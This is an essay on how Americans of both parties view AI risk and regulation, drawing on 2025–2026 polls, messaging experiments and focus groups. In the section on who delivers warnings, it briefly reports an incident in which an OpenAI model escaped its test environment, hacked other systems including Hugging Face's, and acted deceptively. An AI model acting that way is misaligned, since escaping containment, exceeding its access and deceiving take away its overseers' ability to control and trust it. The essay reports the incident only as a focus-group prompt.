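Politicians who cross party lines on AI have considerable public support. In a September 2026 survey by The Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans, including most supporters of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed much more on speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

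Someone could cite the same survey as proof of either a consensus or a party gap of more than 20 points. Anyone who wants to keep AI risk from dividing the parties needs to know which questions already divide them, and why.

### Why the gap depends on the question

Other pollsters have found a wide range of partisan gaps, and they have different reasons for asking. Pew Research Center, which published *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and Annenberg Public Policy Center, which published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are nonpartisan research centers. YouGov (2026) ran its poll with The Economist, and Fox News (2026) had a Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly direct its poll. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published *On Artificial Intelligence*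 (2026). The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is a think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) noted.

| View | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
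| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
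| Create a federal agency to oversee AI | Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| The most powerful AI systems should have an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 points |

The near tie between the parties on general concern may not be stable. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Republicans' concern then fell while Democrats' rose, and the two met at about 50%. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans more concerned than excited. Its question and sample differed from Pew's, but the result is consistent with Democrats' concern continuing to rise relative to Republicans'.

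On the question about speed, YouGov found a partisan gap of 5 points around the end of May 2026, and AP-NORC found one of more than 20 points in September. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, so some Republicans may have adopted his view over the summer. But the two polls used different samples and wording, which could produce different results even if nobody changed their mind. To settle this, one of the organizations would have to repeat its own question.

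Annenberg's 22-point gap on regulation arose mainly because 31% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Few people in either party thought it had done too much (9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats). People are probably more satisfied with the government's record when their own party runs it. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found a similar gap in October, with 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanting the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

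### Grading the president

Republicans and Democrats have each had more confidence in the government to regulate AI when their own party held the presidency. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, these shares had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. AI and its risks also changed over those two years, but that alone would not explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident in federal regulation of AI, compared with 36% of all voters.

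The gap became much larger when pollsters named politicians. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump if she had won the 2024 election. This 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Respondents were also more likely to say that Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI than on any other issue. So AI is less partisan than most subjects, but a question about it can still divide the parties deeply when it compares their leaders.

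Attitudes toward AI companies have also split by party. In 2024, about 60% of each party's supporters had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years later, Democrats were 12 points more distrustful than Republicans. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People may judge these companies partly by how well they get along with the president.

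Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do, but few in either party trust them to put safety first. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes blocking state AI laws, 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety," according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

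### Agreement on specific rules

Partisan gaps are smallest when pollsters describe a specific rule and leave out who would get credit for it. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the standards. Only 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI, a policy the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 the year before.

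Some of this agreement comes from the way the questions were written. Respondents had to agree or disagree with the statements about control, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and few people would object to an off switch. In the choice between standards and no regulation, the option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the option for no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity to users. The institute paired many of its other questions with counterarguments, which makes them a better test, but it recruited participants from volunteer web panels.

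The survey is also too small to show that the parties agree exactly. With about 340 Republicans and a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on a party gap is roughly 10 points. Republicans were 2 points more supportive than Democrats of a formal review of AI models before release. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports another AI Policy Institute result on a "formal review process," published within weeks of a June executive order, in which Democrats were 12 points more supportive, 76% to 64%. It is safer to conclude that majorities of both parties support a review, as they did in both results.

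The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave people background information and arguments for and against each policy before they answered. Majorities of both parties still favored five proposals for regulating AI, although many people found the argument that regulation would harm innovation persuasive, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For its 2026 surveys in competitive states and districts, the program chose policies that majorities of both parties had supported nationally. Those surveys are therefore good evidence that bipartisan agreement exists in those places, but they can't show how common it is across AI policy.

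Support for international cooperation on AI depends on how the question describes it. When Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Yet the Program for Public Consultation found large majorities of both parties in favor of international treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs and ban weapons that fire without a direct human command. Republicans may have answered Fox's question based on a general dislike of foreign constraints, but judged the treaties on their specific terms.

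Unusually, opinion on data centers has moved quickly in both parties. Between the Annenberg surveys of February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The partisan gap shrank only from 18 points to 15, but by the second survey most Republicans were opposed too. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a local data center if its AI systems had to meet safety, security and other standards.

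### Political speeches about AI and jobs

Polls can't show what would happen to these opinions if politicians started arguing about AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement.

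The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote automation and AI and to protect workers. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

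They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and gave reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
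| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Is willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |
| Chooses the balanced petition, among people willing to sign one | +3.9 | +6.1 | No clear effect |

The statements moved policy opinions in the expected directions, but the optimistic and balanced ones made people less willing to sign a petition, and the pessimistic one did not make them more willing. A politician who convinced people that AI threatened jobs did not get more signatures as a result.

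Battiston and colleagues measured polarization by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition rather than the balanced one. Polarization fell by this measure because the statements mostly influenced people who initially held the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Some optimists then moved to the balanced petition, while others signed nothing, which accounts for part of the fall in polarization.

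This is encouraging because it means political argument about a new technology doesn't have to push people to extremes. But the experiment measured the distance between optimists and pessimists, not between parties, and its effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. The speaker was fictional, so participants had no party leader to follow or oppose. If Trump had given the optimistic speech and Harris the pessimistic one, the statements might have polarized Republicans and Democrats.

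There are other reasons for caution. The statements increased polarization among some groups, including people over 65 and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements. Two months later, they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

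Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties had said so little about AI. Voters' views were moderate, and speeches didn't mobilize them, so a party had little to gain by making AI its issue. That explanation was reasonable for 2024, but by the 2026 midterms data centers had become a prominent subject in major races, which suggests politicians had found a part of the issue that did mobilize people.

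### Which dangers people find compelling

Campaigners also have to decide which danger to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity). Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI.

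Each participant saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose instead of rating everything highly. Among the themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

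Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced, but the experiment didn't test these explanations. It also lacked a control group that saw no messages, so it ranked the themes without measuring whether any of them changed opinions. A message about extinction could be ranked last and still persuade people, and the top-ranked message could appeal to people without leading them to act. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

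The most compelling theme may divide the parties more than another theme would. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to harm employment, a gap of 16 points. The gap was 21 points for the environment but only 9 each for privacy and children's online safety. Children came second in the ranking of messages, and the three messages about them performed more consistently than those on any other theme. On this evidence, a campaign seeking support from both parties would do better to start with children than with jobs.

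The environment looks like the riskiest topic to start with, because arguments about it can raise or lower support for regulating AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 2,142 Americans on messages about AI's environmental effects. People who read a positive message became more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation.

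### Who delivers the warning

Evidence on messengers is weaker because it comes mostly from focus groups and advocacy. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to record their reactions as they listen.

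In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do. Trusting a company to make a useful product is different from believing its chief executive when he says the product could cause a catastrophe. Conservatives may have heard the warnings as hype or self-promotion.

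For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story made catastrophic risks plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

The incident was one of several changes. The new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the incident. People in a focus group also influence one another. The result is a good reason to run a randomized experiment, and it fits the ranking of messages, where dangers close to people's own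 experience did best. That ranking was made before the incident, so existential risk might score higher now.

Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures, such as a "kill switch" or mandatory incident reports, to "more regulation" in general, which they associated with bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the measures, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them. Participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign may not need to persuade people that AI could destroy humanity before asking them to support safety tests.

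*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. Participants responded to statements from Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley and the AI investor Marc Andreessen. According to the institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with the Pope's statement that AI must serve the human good, and with Hawley's that AI is a threat, than with Andreessen's that it may be one of the best things people have ever made.

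This doesn't show that the Pope or Hawley is an effective messenger, because each man said something different and almost anyone can agree that a technology should serve the human good. Conservative Catholics' reaction to Pope Francis's letter on climate change is another reason for doubt.

Some advocates have tried using a messenger from the audience's own political side without waiting for experiments. In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, spoke about superintelligent AI at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He said many people find extinction too speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that AI would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, warned that families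 would end up on welfare, and called superintelligence a false god.

Miller shared his audience's politics and built his arguments on its values. He judged the talk fairly successful because of the questions afterward and the interest from conservative media, but neither shows how many people changed their minds. He also described AI developers as mostly liberal atheists and called them political enemies. That may have helped him with this audience, but a liberal who heard the talk could easily conclude that fear of AI is a conservative position. To avoid a party split, an advocate would have to appeal to conservative values without portraying liberals as enemies.

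### The missing test of party cues

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied which party supports an AI safety policy and measured whether people followed the cue. Such an experiment would be the most informative test of whether AI could become polarized by party, as climate change did.

In one of the closest experiments, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a chatbot. A short message that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. This suggests that a partisan label can damage trust in an AI system, but the experiment did not measure views on rules for AI.

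*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a registered trial in which 600 to 800 people would reflect on their economic identity, cultural identity or neither, then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI. The trial does not include party cues. It is also small, so it could reliably detect only differences between identity groups of about half a standard deviation or more, which is a large effect for a short exercise.

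In a direct test, researchers would describe one policy, such as mandatory safety tests before a model's release, and randomly vary whether they say Democrats, Republicans, both parties or no particular party proposed it. They would need roughly 1,300 Democrats and 1,300 Republicans for each version to estimate how much it changes the party gap with a margin of error of 5 points. Testing all four versions would take more than 10,000 people, about ten times as many as a typical poll.

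Survey evidence suggests that cues would matter. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, and the correlation between their two answers was only 0.55 on local data centers and 0.64 on AI's expected impact. Some of that inconsistency is ordinary survey noise, but many people probably haven't settled on a view. Many also haven't settled on a party to trust. In the AP-NORC survey, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

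That uncertainty also makes this a good time to run the experiment, because participants can still believe that either party might have proposed a safety rule.
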